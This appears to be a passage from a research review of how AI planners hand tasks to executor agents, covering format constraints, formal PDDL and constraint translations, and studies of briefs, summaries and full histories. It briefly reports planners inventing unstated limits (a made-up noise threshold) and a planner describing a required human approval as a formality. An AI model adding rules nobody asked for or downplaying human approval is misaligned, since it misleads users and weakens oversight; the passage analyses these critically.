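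Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the argument with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models on the same tasks with and without format rules. The rules often lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when told only to answer in JSON, and 49.3% when it also had to use particular fields. The rules did less harm on classification tasks and sometimes helped. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at choosing a diagnosis from a fixed list.

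One cause may be the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues found that in a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A language model writes its output in order, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning. When Tam and colleagues let models answer in prose first and convert the answer afterwards, most of them scored almost the same as with no format rule.

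In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair because the models had received different prompts for prose and for JSON. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, listing the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts and got slightly higher scores with structured output: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. He works for .txt, which sells software for structured output, and he tested only one small model, but the fault in the prompt is easy to see. Another developer found the criticisms convincing in a later blog post, but still titled it *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*.

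Results from 2025 on strict output formats were mixed. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a strict format with no room for reasoning limits the kinds of problem a model can solve. It also cites an experiment by Raspanti and colleagues in which strict format rules made models better at translating text into logic by preventing malformed output.

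Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing tasks, using four formats. They examined whether the harm came from the request for a format or from the software that enforces it by blocking any token that would break the rules. In six open-weight models, which anyone can download, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain.

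Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored slightly higher on average when a format was requested but not enforced. However, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points under enforced XML, another format with named fields. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm from a fixed format depends on how much capacity a model has to spare. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% with a long, detailed JSON form, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of Haiku's drop came from a lack of space rather than worse reasoning: about half of its JSON answers had hit the length limit, and when Fan quadrupled the limit, its score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without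 running out of space, and a higher limit didn't help.

Haiku's score also fell as the form got longer, from 90.3% with a short form that had one field for its reasoning to 86.0% with a medium one and 55.3% with the long one.

Fan's results for the strongest models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but with 133 problems this could be chance. When Fan later repeated the long-form test on Sonnet 4.6, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's servers, because Sonnet's other scores held steady. If that explanation is wrong, Sonnet is less robust than the main result suggests. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

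Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which model did the task and whether it could reason first. Old or small models can do much worse when they must fill in a long form without reasoning first, while most recent closed models show little or no loss. Lee and colleagues found that having open-weight models answer freely and then reformat significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two.

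Planners usually write a brief inside a tool call. In one of Fan's smaller tests, GPT-4o mini had to answer through a tool. It wrote only the contents of the tool's fields, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write out its reasoning before calling the tool, scored 88%, about the same as in free text. Most agents can reason between tool calls, so a planner should seldom have to write a brief without reasoning first, though a developer could set the software to require an immediate handoff.

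The order of the fields may matter for the same reason. In the form for the dinner, "Constraints" comes before "Background" and "Reason", so a planner that hasn't reasoned about the brief beforehand would decide what is binding before writing down who is coming and why. If it wrote about the guests and the merger first, it might be more likely to add "no steps" and to check whether two rooms would do. Nobody seems to have tested this on briefs, but the fields are easy to reorder.

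## Translating the request into a formal language

A program can't test a restaurant against a brief written in prose. If the brief is a formal specification, in which every expression has one exact meaning, a program can check a proposed answer or search for one itself. Writing the brief in JSON is not enough, since a field called "atmosphere" can still contain the word "quiet", which has no exact meaning.

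Translating a request into a formal language helps a planner because the request only has to be interpreted once. A program then enforces each translated limit throughout the search, so most of the risk of misunderstanding is in the translation.

### From a request to a checked plan

The standard language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem has two files, as Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Planetarium*. The domain file describes what stays constant, including the actions anyone can take. The problem file describes the objects, starting state and goal of one case.

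A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must all be true before anyone can take it. It also has a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). Taking the action produces the new state

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

For the dinner, the action "book venue v" might have two preconditions: v is free on 12 March, and the user has approved v. Booking v adds the fact that v is booked and deletes the fact that v is free. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state containing every goal fact.

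A language model reads the user's request and the domain file, and writes the problem file. A parser checks the file's grammar, a conventional search program (called a solver in this report) looks for a plan, and a validator replays the plan one action at a time. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these checks reliably expose undeclared objects, misused terms and missing starting facts when these errors make a problem invalid or unsolvable. A plan that passes leads from the stated start to the stated goal, but the checks can't establish that the user wanted that goal.

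LLM+P, released in 2023, was an early system that took this approach. At the time, GPT-4 solved only about 35% of simple planning problems when it had to write the plan itself, whereas any plan a solver finds is guaranteed to be correct. Zuo and colleagues say that using them together combines the strengths of both, since the model handles the English and the solver searches for a plan.

An expert usually writes the domain file in advance, which fixes the terms the model can use. If the expert defined no term for guests mixing with each other, the model can't include mixing in the goal, even if it understood the user well.

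When the task is to choose something rather than order a series of actions, a constraint solver is often a better fit. The model writes the conditions, and the solver either returns a choice that meets them all or proves that no option does. If an executor browsing restaurant websites finds no match, it can't prove that none exists.

### The dinner in four constraints

A planner might translate the search for a venue v like this, with noise in decibels:

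- seats(v) ≥ 40
- cost(v) ≤ 2,000
- step_free(v) = true
- noise(v) ≤ 65

Suppose an executor has collected figures for three independent restaurants:

| Restaurant | Rooms | Seats | Total cost | Step-free | Noise | Meets all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family-run | Two of 20 | 40 | 1,840 euros | Yes | 60 dB | Yes |
| Plainer menu | One | 40 | 1,960 euros | Yes | 67 dB | No |
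| Near the office | One | 40 | 2,010 euros | Yes | 62 dB | No |

The solver returns the family-run restaurant, the only one of the three where the two merged teams would probably spend the evening apart.

The restaurant with the plainer menu fails on noise. But the user only said she liked quiet places and never gave a number, so the planner had to supply one. A limit of 65 decibels may have seemed reasonable, though she might well have found 67 quiet enough. The planner has added an assumption and turned a preference into a rule, and in the specification the invented limit looks just like the budget she did state.

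The restaurant near the office is ten euros over budget. The translation is exact, because she did say 2,000, but people tend to give budgets in round numbers, and she would happily pay ten euros more to have everyone in one room. A language model working from a prose brief would quite likely mention the restaurant in its report, whereas a solver discards it unless somebody has programmed it to list near misses.

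The family-run restaurant passes because seats(v) adds up all the rooms, and nothing in the specification reflects why she is holding the dinner.

If another party had already taken the family-run restaurant, the solver would have correctly proved that no venue on the list meets the specification. The planner might then tell the user that her dinner is impossible on this budget, even though she would have been glad to book either of the others.

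### Where the weights come from

The usual reply to these examples is to make some of the constraints soft. A solver must meet every hard constraint, but it may break a soft one at a price, and it looks for the option with the lowest total penalty. For the dinner, the seats and the step-free access could stay hard, and the solver could minimise

penalty(v) = (euros over 2,000) + b × (decibels over 65) + c × (1 if the guests are in separate rooms, otherwise 0)

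The weight b is the number of euros it is worth paying to avoid one extra decibel, and c is the number it is worth paying to avoid separate rooms. The family-run restaurant has a penalty of c, the one with the plainer menu 2b, and the one near the office 10.

If the planner leaves out the rooms, c is zero and the family-run restaurant still wins, whatever the value of b. Soft constraints can't restore a wish that the planner left out. With c at 50 and b at 3, the plainer menu wins with a penalty of 6. If b is 8, its penalty is 16 and the restaurant near the office wins. The choice between these two depends entirely on b, the penalty per decibel, which the user has never considered.

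She could help by comparing two restaurants. If she prefers the one near the office to the one with the plainer menu, then 2b must be more than 10, so b is more than 5. But one answer gives only a bound, and each further question takes up time that delegation was supposed to save her. Her past bookings might also help, if she has any and they were for similar occasions. Otherwise the planner has to guess, and a guessed weight is harder to notice than a guessed limit, because a user might object to "no more than 65 decibels" but few people would know whether to object to b = 3.

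Ranking the preferences needs fewer numbers. The planner could tell the solver to rank one room first and low noise second, but the solver would then accept any amount of noise to get one room.

Some requirements shouldn't have a weight. If steps at the entrance carried a 100-euro penalty, the solver would choose a cellar restaurant over an accessible one that was 150 euros over budget.

### Valid form and correct meaning

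Early tests of these systems often counted a translation as correct if a solver could find a plan for it. Zuo and colleagues objected that a model can write a solvable problem that has nothing to do with the request. Their benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct PDDL for three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. To compare a model's version with the correct one, a program first adds to each goal everything that must also be true once the goal is met. It then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two problems identical, so files that look different can still count as the same problem.

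In 2024, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Part of this gap came from a less serious error. The models often added object types that the given domain file didn't use, probably because they had seen other versions of the same toy worlds in training.

Two years later, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 60 of these problems, allowing up to three attempts with feedback (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*). The table lists their results for runs without worked examples beneath the 2024 figures for GPT-4o, which had one attempt at each problem in the full test set.

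| Model | Parsed | Solvable | Correct meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The feedback explains little of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 already scored 93.2% on its first attempts and Opus 4.7 scored 96.7%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on this benchmark have the correct meaning, but those figures are for models from 2024. The strongest models now rarely mistranslate small problems that come with a complete description.

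It is harder to tell how well they handle quantities. Rosa and colleagues also used 60 problems involving times or numbers, each with a clause naming what the solver should minimise or maximise. The software accepted 93 to 100% of the translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference version. A match required the same objects, facts, goals and optimisation clause, though names could differ. Rosa and colleagues warn that a mismatch need not be an error. On the toy worlds, all of Opus 4.7's translations had the correct meaning, but only 76.7% matched. The share of correct translations for numerical problems could therefore be much higher than 25%. However, Rosa and colleagues also found missing and incorrect optimisation clauses, and the weights for the dinner would go in that clause.

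Their software also included a critic, a language model that compared each translation with the English description. When they checked 24 outputs by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. GPT-4.1-mini was the critic in the main experiments, and a stronger model might do better. A poor critic can also make translations worse. In one set of GPT-4.1-mini runs, the share of translations matching the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after repairs.

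### Getting the terms to refer to the right things

Temporal logic is another family of formal languages, used for requirements about time and order, such as "never pay a deposit before the user has approved the venue". The published results look much worse than those for PDDL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a specialised system whose formulas were well formed 93.7% of the time and correct 27.8% of the time. *LTLGuard* (2026), a framework for small models, raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but its share of correct formulas only from 7.1% to 38.5%. These scores are a poor guide to what a current planner could do, because they come from small or specialised models, and the general-purpose models in the NeuroNL2LTL comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. They do show that software can force a model to write valid formulas without ensuring that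 the formulas are correct.

*GinSign* (2025) helps to locate the problem by scoring the logical structure of a translation separately from whether each term referred to the right thing in the setting. An earlier system got the structure right in 95 to 99% of cases across three settings, but its score fell to between 46 and 60% when the terms also had to be right.

The same thing could easily happen with the dinner if a planner correctly wrote that the venue must be step-free, but linked step_free(v) to a database entry that covers only the street door. The restaurant might have a level entrance and six stairs down to the dining room. A planner could also confuse "the guests can reach the table without using stairs", which allows a venue with both stairs and a lift, with "there are no stairs between the door and the table", which rules it out. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement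 Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) treats a similar confusion, between something that can be reached and something that must always hold, as a critical error even when the formula compiles.

### Requests that don't fit the language

Nearly all these tests start from a description that contains the whole problem. For one of the benchmarks that Rosa and colleagues used, a program had generated the English description from the correct PDDL using templates. A user planning a dinner has no complete formal specification from which to write her request.

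In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used requests closer to ordinary ones. They collected 90 informally worded goals from colleagues at their company, which uses planning software to test video games. More than half came from people with no experience of PDDL who hadn't seen the domain files. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary and objects, and the correct response to those was to explain why. Six models from 2025 responded correctly 92 to 96% of the time, with one syntax error in 540 responses. But each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that could not be expressed.

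An earlier version of the prompt led to many more of these false translations. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by telling the models why a goal might be impossible to express, for example because it was too ambiguous or the domain had no matching term. They didn't check whether the models' explanations were accurate.

One reason to attempt a formal translation is that it can expose missing information that a prose brief would hide. A planner can write "somewhere quiet" in prose without setting a noise limit, but it can't complete noise(v) ≤ … without a number. It can report that the number is missing if its instructions allow that, but if it has to produce a complete specification every time, it will make up a number.

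Someone also has to check the translation, and a real request has no reference version to compare it with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* makes this point about new domains. It also cites earlier work in which a system translated requests into temporal logic with 86.1% accuracy when it could resolve ambiguities interactively, and 44.4% when it couldn't.

The user is the obvious person to check the formula, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training can't easily tell whether a valid formula matches what they meant. The study therefore has the model briefly explain each formula, linking parts of the request to parts of the formula. This would probably catch the noise limit, because the user would see "65 decibels" and could disagree. It is less likely to catch the two rooms, because an explanation of the formula is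 unlikely to mention something the formula doesn't contain.

### Earlier languages for software agents

Researchers tried to give software agents an exact common language long before language models existed. KQML, from the early 1990s, and the later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) labelled every message with the act it performed, such as informing or requesting. FIPA defined these acts by the sender's state of mind. To "inform" another agent of a fact, an agent had to believe the fact and intend the other to believe it.

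In 1998 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh separately criticised this approach. Wooldridge argued that a standard is of little use if nobody can verify that a program complies with it, and there was no general way to determine what a program believed. Singh objected that private mental states are the wrong basis for a public language, and proposed defining messages by the commitments they create, which an observer can track. Work on such languages continues, for example in Mallick and Chebolu's *μACP* (2026), a formal calculus for communication between agents with limited resources.

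The criticism also applies to briefs, because a planner can label a line "user requirement" in perfect syntax even if the user never required it. Singh's remedy applies too, because a quotation from the user is public in his sense.

### Where exactness is worth the trouble

Exact statements work best when what they describe is also exact. The clearest case is an interface between two programs, since a machine-readable description can include details such as the field name that planners left out in AppSci-Bench. Dates, headcounts and firm spending limits can also be stated exactly.

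Permissions also suit a formal language, because software can enforce them. TechInformed's *Google DeepMind proposes intelligent delegation for enterprise AI agents* describes a proposal that whoever delegates a task should also delegate a defined scope of authority. For example, an executor booking a venue could have permission to hold a table but not to pay a deposit.

Formal notation also helps with the order of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes workflows drawn as graphs, where a "human node" pauses the run until a person gives input or approval. Even if a planner described an approval as a formality, as in Sun's experiment, the run would still stop there. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that teams coordinating through a task graph used fewer tokens and had fewer file conflicts and duplicated outputs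 than several standard designs, with equal or better accuracy. Exact notation can also use fewer tokens than prose. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a system called CodeAgents replaced prose plans with Python-style pseudocode and improved both accuracy and token use.

These gains concern how the work proceeds and don't depend on knowing much about the user. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a system for scientific computing, each step receives exactly typed inputs, while the model that chooses the next step gets a summary of the user's request. That summary can leave out details of the user's purpose even though the numbers are passed on exactly.

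A formal statement also constrains an executor only if a program acts on it. If the planner pastes "cost(v) ≤ 2,000" into a brief for a language model, the model reads it as text, much as it would read the English. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, using graphs of what each player believed. Only putting the graph in the prompt made little difference for strong models. When software used the graph to shortlist the moves a model could choose from, success on the harder questions about other players' beliefs rose from 20% to 100%.

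Routed Graph Handoff, a method from 2026, chooses between a typed graph and prose for each handoff. A typed graph is a set of labelled items, such as facts and constraints, with labelled links between them. Choosing case by case makes sense when some handoffs are mostly quantities and others are mostly explanation. But the dinner brief needs both, with the date and headcount as exact values and the merger of the two teams in the user's own words.

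Labels can also keep a guess from being mistaken for a requirement. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a system for group decisions by several agents, has separate types for facts, assumptions, hard and soft constraints, and open questions, and stores a confidence level and a source with each item. In such a graph, the planner could enter 65 decibels as its own assumption, with low confidence. But the label has no effect once the solver starts, because the solver needs a number and treats all numbers alike.

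The planner could use the labels by running the solver twice, once with its own assumptions and once without them. Without the noise limit, the restaurant with the plainer menu becomes eligible, at 1,960 euros and with everyone in one room. The second run would show the planner that a limit it had made up was excluding a venue the user might prefer.

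## Longer briefs and full histories

A planner that doesn't know what the user means by "quiet" could give the executor everything she said about noise, or even the whole conversation, instead of inventing a decibel limit. The executor would then judge each restaurant against that record. By the data-processing inequality, the full conversation contains at least as much information about her as a brief written from it, but models often make poor use of long texts.

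For the dinner, the choices from least to most might look like this:

| What the executor receives | What it preserves | Tokens | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short brief | The bare instructions | 40 | Background, preferences and reasons are missing |
| Long brief | Whatever the planner thought relevant, as the planner understood it | 400 | The planner's misreadings look like facts |
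| Long brief with quotations | Also the user's own wording on some points | 600 | The planner may quote the wrong passages, or ones she has since taken back |
| Full history | Everything the user and the planner said | 15,000 | Current requirements sit among withdrawn ones and the planner's mistakes |
| Copy of the planner's conversation | Also the planner's standing instructions and the web pages it has opened | 60,000 | As above, and the executor may adopt assumptions it ought to check |

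The token counts are rough guesses for an hour of conversation. The executor reads a full history as a document. With a copy, it starts from the planner's own context and receives its task as the next message.

The difference in cost is larger than the table shows, because the software resends the whole context to the model at every step. Over 20 steps, the short brief adds 800 tokens of input and the copy adds 1.2 million. Prompt caching reduces the cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a request and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Coding histories can be much longer. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of software bugs.

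### Notes on rules the writer hasn't worked out

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much of what it learns a model can write down for a successor. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has already made one other move. The player has to discover all of this by trial and error.

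Each attempt, or life, allows a few dozen moves and earns up to five marks for progress. The layout changes between lives but the rules stay the same, so knowing the rules helps in a new life, while a memorised route does not. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of lives with no information and in 95.8% with a 300-character statement of the rules.

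Liu then compared two ways of learning over eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each received only a 300-character note from the agent before it. All six models did worse in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. For four of the six, the chain finished at about the level the single agent had reached after four lives.

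A new agent that received the complete record of earlier screens and actions did about as well as the original agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the later lives, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| What each new player received | Marks out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
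| The same, as a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 |
| 600-character note | 2.48 |
| 1,500-character note | 3.83 |
| 3,000-character note | 3.65 |
| 300-character note, written from the record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |

Letting the writer read the full record more than doubled the score, although the next player still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra on each model's worst worlds. It recovered only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all 56 worlds, it recovered about 60% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

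The prescribed ledger made little difference at 300 characters and did worse than an ordinary note at 600. Longer notes did help, which Liu attributes to their having room for raw observations alongside conclusions. A model that hasn't worked out a rule can't state it in any format, and it may also drop the observations that would have revealed the rule to someone else, because it can't tell that they matter. The notes fit this account. Once a note stated a fact correctly, the next note usually kept it (nearly 90% of the time for the two strongest models), but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. In worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

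A user's taste can be a hidden rule of this kind. Suppose she had never mentioned the merger and had turned down a restaurant with booths, another with a main room and a gallery, and a garden with tables for six, saying only that they didn't feel right. The planner might conclude that she wants somewhere smarter and write that in the brief. If it also listed the three rejected venues, an executor that looked up their layouts might notice that each would have split up the party. The planner hadn't found that rule, so it couldn't have stated it in a brief of any length, and it would have put the same wrong guess in a field for her reason.

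This extends Liu's result some way beyond the evidence. The worlds are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. No published experiment appears to test whether quoting a user or listing what she rejected has the same benefit as a longer note about a game.

There is firmer support for writing each new brief from the conversation rather than from an earlier brief. The planner should do this if the first venue search fails and it has to brief a second executor. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the model's working context and showing it to whoever writes the next summary. This takes more storage but no room in the executor's context. It would also help the planner if the software has already summarised the planner's own conversation.

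### Short reports from a robot

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, tested an arrangement that passes on very little context. A main agent directs a simulated robot arm by giving an executor one subgoal at a time, in words. The executor studies the camera images, chooses where to grip an object, corrects its failed attempts, and sends back a short report on what happened and why. Both run on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

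For comparison, a single agent did the same work with the same tools in one continuous conversation. In 120 attempts at 40 tasks, the arrangement with short reports succeeded 54 times (45.0%) and the single agent 49 times (40.8%). The single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens, about 2.9 million per attempt against 597,000, and cost 2.4 times as much. The two made almost the same number of model calls, so the difference in tokens came from how much text each call carried.

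The saving is large, but five extra successes in 120 could easily be chance. The short reports also went from the executor to the main agent, the opposite direction from a brief. The main agent could evidently manage without a log of every failed grip, but that is weak evidence that an executor could manage without the user's conversation, particularly since each task began with a plain instruction and had no user to talk to.

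### Long texts and changed minds

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides more direct evidence that long inputs do harm. It tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. Performance fell similarly when that information came immediately before the question. An executor with the full history might therefore find the remark about stairs but use it less well.

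As a remedy, the study suggests having the model recite the relevant evidence before it starts on the problem. A planner that passes on a long history could ask the executor to begin by listing what the user said about cost, access and the purpose of the evening. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may handle long inputs better.

Cutting text can do more harm than leaving it in. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) had agents carry out tasks of 2 to 32 steps with their context left alone, padded with extra text or compressed. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the context left alone, 33% with padding and 50% with compression. Padding lowered success at every length but didn't make the decline steeper. The study attributes the decline mainly to having many interdependent steps, and warns against simply truncating the context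 to save money.

A planner writing a brief can choose what to keep with the next task in mind. When software instead summarises after a fixed number of turns, regardless of what the agent is doing, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that the summary often falls in the middle of a subgoal and erases details the agent still needs.

Histories also contain things that are no longer true. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux from tasks with existing tests or graders, such as writing a program or querying a database. They spread each task over a dialogue in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements but ends up wanting exactly what the original task asked for. Eight models fully solved 58 to 64% of 125 tasks when they were given the final request directly, and 18 to 26% in the dialogues with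 the most changes.

The number of turns explains little of this drop. In a control test, the user stated the final request at the start and then spent as many turns confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the dialogue with changes. In a separate test with one model, though, scores on choosing the right tool call rose slightly as the number of changes increased.

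Summarising the dialogue didn't solve the problem. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 with the plain dialogue, 0.354 with a running summary and 0.392 with another form of compression. Zhang and colleagues note that a summary can keep both an old value and its replacement, so the model has to work out which one applies.

They also tried adding a perfect statement of the final requirements to the dialogue. The score rose to 0.549, well below the 0.778 the model achieved from the final request alone. So even an executor with a correct brief may do worse if it also has to read the conversation behind it. The two set-ups also differ in form, so the old requirements may not account for the whole gap. In another test, where the agent used tools to fill orders and make bookings, restating the final request at the end closed the gap in partial credit entirely.

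Suppose the user first asked for a dinner for 30 on 5 March, then changed the headcount to 40 and the date to 12 March. An executor with the whole conversation has both dates and both headcounts, and might phone a restaurant about the wrong ones. It could also rely on a conclusion that depended on the old date. If the planner had ruled out a restaurant because it was closed on 5 March, that restaurant is a candidate again, but nothing in the transcript indicates this.

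Zhang and colleagues' remedy, StateForge, has a model keep a running list of the requirements that still apply. When the user withdraws one, the model removes it and any conclusions that rested on it. This raised Qwen's score from 0.367 to 0.467, but simple recaps with the same number of model calls and tokens did not do significantly worse. The benefit may therefore come from restating the request rather than from the form of the list. A planner restates the request when it writes a brief, which is a good reason to write one even when the executor will also receive the history.

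### Histories of coding work

The most detailed comparisons of short and long handoffs come from programming. *Handoff Debt* used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for each fix. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B began each task. The experimenters interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. These interruptions produced 181 partly finished jobs.

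Three models then took over each job under four conditions: with the edited files alone, or with the files plus a prose summary, structured notes or the full log of the first agent's work. Every successor also had the original task description. The table gives the share of jobs that ended up solved and, in brackets, the median number of events, meaning the successor's actions and their results.

| Successor | Files only | Summary | Structured notes | Full log |
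| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% (99) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) | 52.5% (41) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% (49) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) | 49.2% (21) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% (175) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) | 49.2% (73) |

All three successors solved the most tasks with the full log. The gains from notes could be due to chance for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Devstral. The saving in effort is clearer. An agent with only the files had to work out what its predecessor had changed and rerun the same tests. The full log made the successor's first prompt long, typically 87,000 characters against about 10,000 with notes, but it still cut total tokens by 50 to 59% compared with the files alone. Qwen used the fewest tokens with the summary, while Devstral used the fewest with the full log.

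The solved rates overstate how much the successors accomplished, because the first agent had already fixed the bug in 61 of the 181 jobs and the successor just had to leave the fix intact. In the 110 jobs that only needed finishing, successors solved 14 to 24% with the files alone and 24 to 28% with whichever form of history worked best for them.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) found that the value of a history depends on which model produced it. They used all 500 tasks in the same collection and switched models partway through, at seven points. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one, either Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model always had the task description and the edited files. The table shows the percentage of tasks still unfinished at the switch that were then solved.

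| What the new model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the old model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the new model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No history | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Cheaper model throughout* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model throughout* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

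A strong model that took over from a weak one did best without the weak model's history. Ganz and colleagues had suspected that a weaker model's wrong turns might anchor its successor, and these results fit that. For the Claude pair, continuing with the full history also cost more, at $1.61 per task. Starting over with Opus cost $0.90, including Haiku's discarded work, and solved ten percentage points more of the tasks.

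In the other direction, when a weak model took over from a strong one, the history helped. The weak model did worst with no history, and a summary by the strong model worked about as well as the full history. Each set-up ran only once per task, so the differences of a point or two mean little, but the drop without any history appeared in both families.

A planner is usually at least as strong as its executors, so the two right-hand columns are closer to the usual case. They suggest that the planner's own account of its work is worth passing on, and that a good summary of it can be enough. The left-hand columns are a warning for anyone who uses a cheap model to talk with the user and a stronger one to carry out the task. The executor may then do better with the user's messages but without the planner's interpretations of them, though this is an inference, because Ganz and colleagues didn't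 separate the two.

In both coding studies, the successor always had the original task description, so the history was never its only source for what the user wanted. The studies measure the extra work of repeating tests and rereading files, but they can't show what an executor loses when it never sees the user's request.

Ganz and colleagues tested 535 tasks in which the requirements arrived piece by piece over a conversation. When they switched models during the conversation, the new model always had the full history. Switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap between the two, while switching from Opus to Haiku recovered only 31%. The stronger model was more useful as the one taking over because that model was the first to have all the requirements. Similarly, a planner that hands the whole conversation to a cheaper executor leaves the weaker model to work out what the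 user finally wants. Even GPT-5.4 often missed a requirement in HSC-Bench when it had the full history.

### Copying the planner's conversation

Developers have nevertheless made it easy to pass on the full conversation. Claude Code now allows forks by default, so Claude can start one without the user asking. Letta, which makes a similar coding tool, copies the planner's conversation to every new executor unless the planner opts out. In September 2026, *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) announced the same feature for Deep Agents, LangChain's framework for building agents, but a fresh context is still the default there.

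A fork in Claude Code has the same standing instructions, tools and earlier messages as the planner, so its first request can reuse the planner's prompt cache. Anthropic says this makes a fork cheaper than a fresh executor for tasks that need the same context. But a fork has to run on the same model, so the developer can't save money by choosing a smaller one.

Bengre and Curme recommend giving the executor a copy of the planner's history when work is already in progress. If the planner has traced an error to a particular function, a forked executor can write the fix without repeating the investigation. They advise against copies for several researchers working in parallel, since each would carry the whole history to answer one narrow question. They also prefer a fresh context for a reviewer, because the planner's diagnosis could anchor its judgement. Soldani similarly warns about an executor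 that inherits the conversation it was supposed to audit independently. This advice comes from practice, and neither source supports it with measurements.

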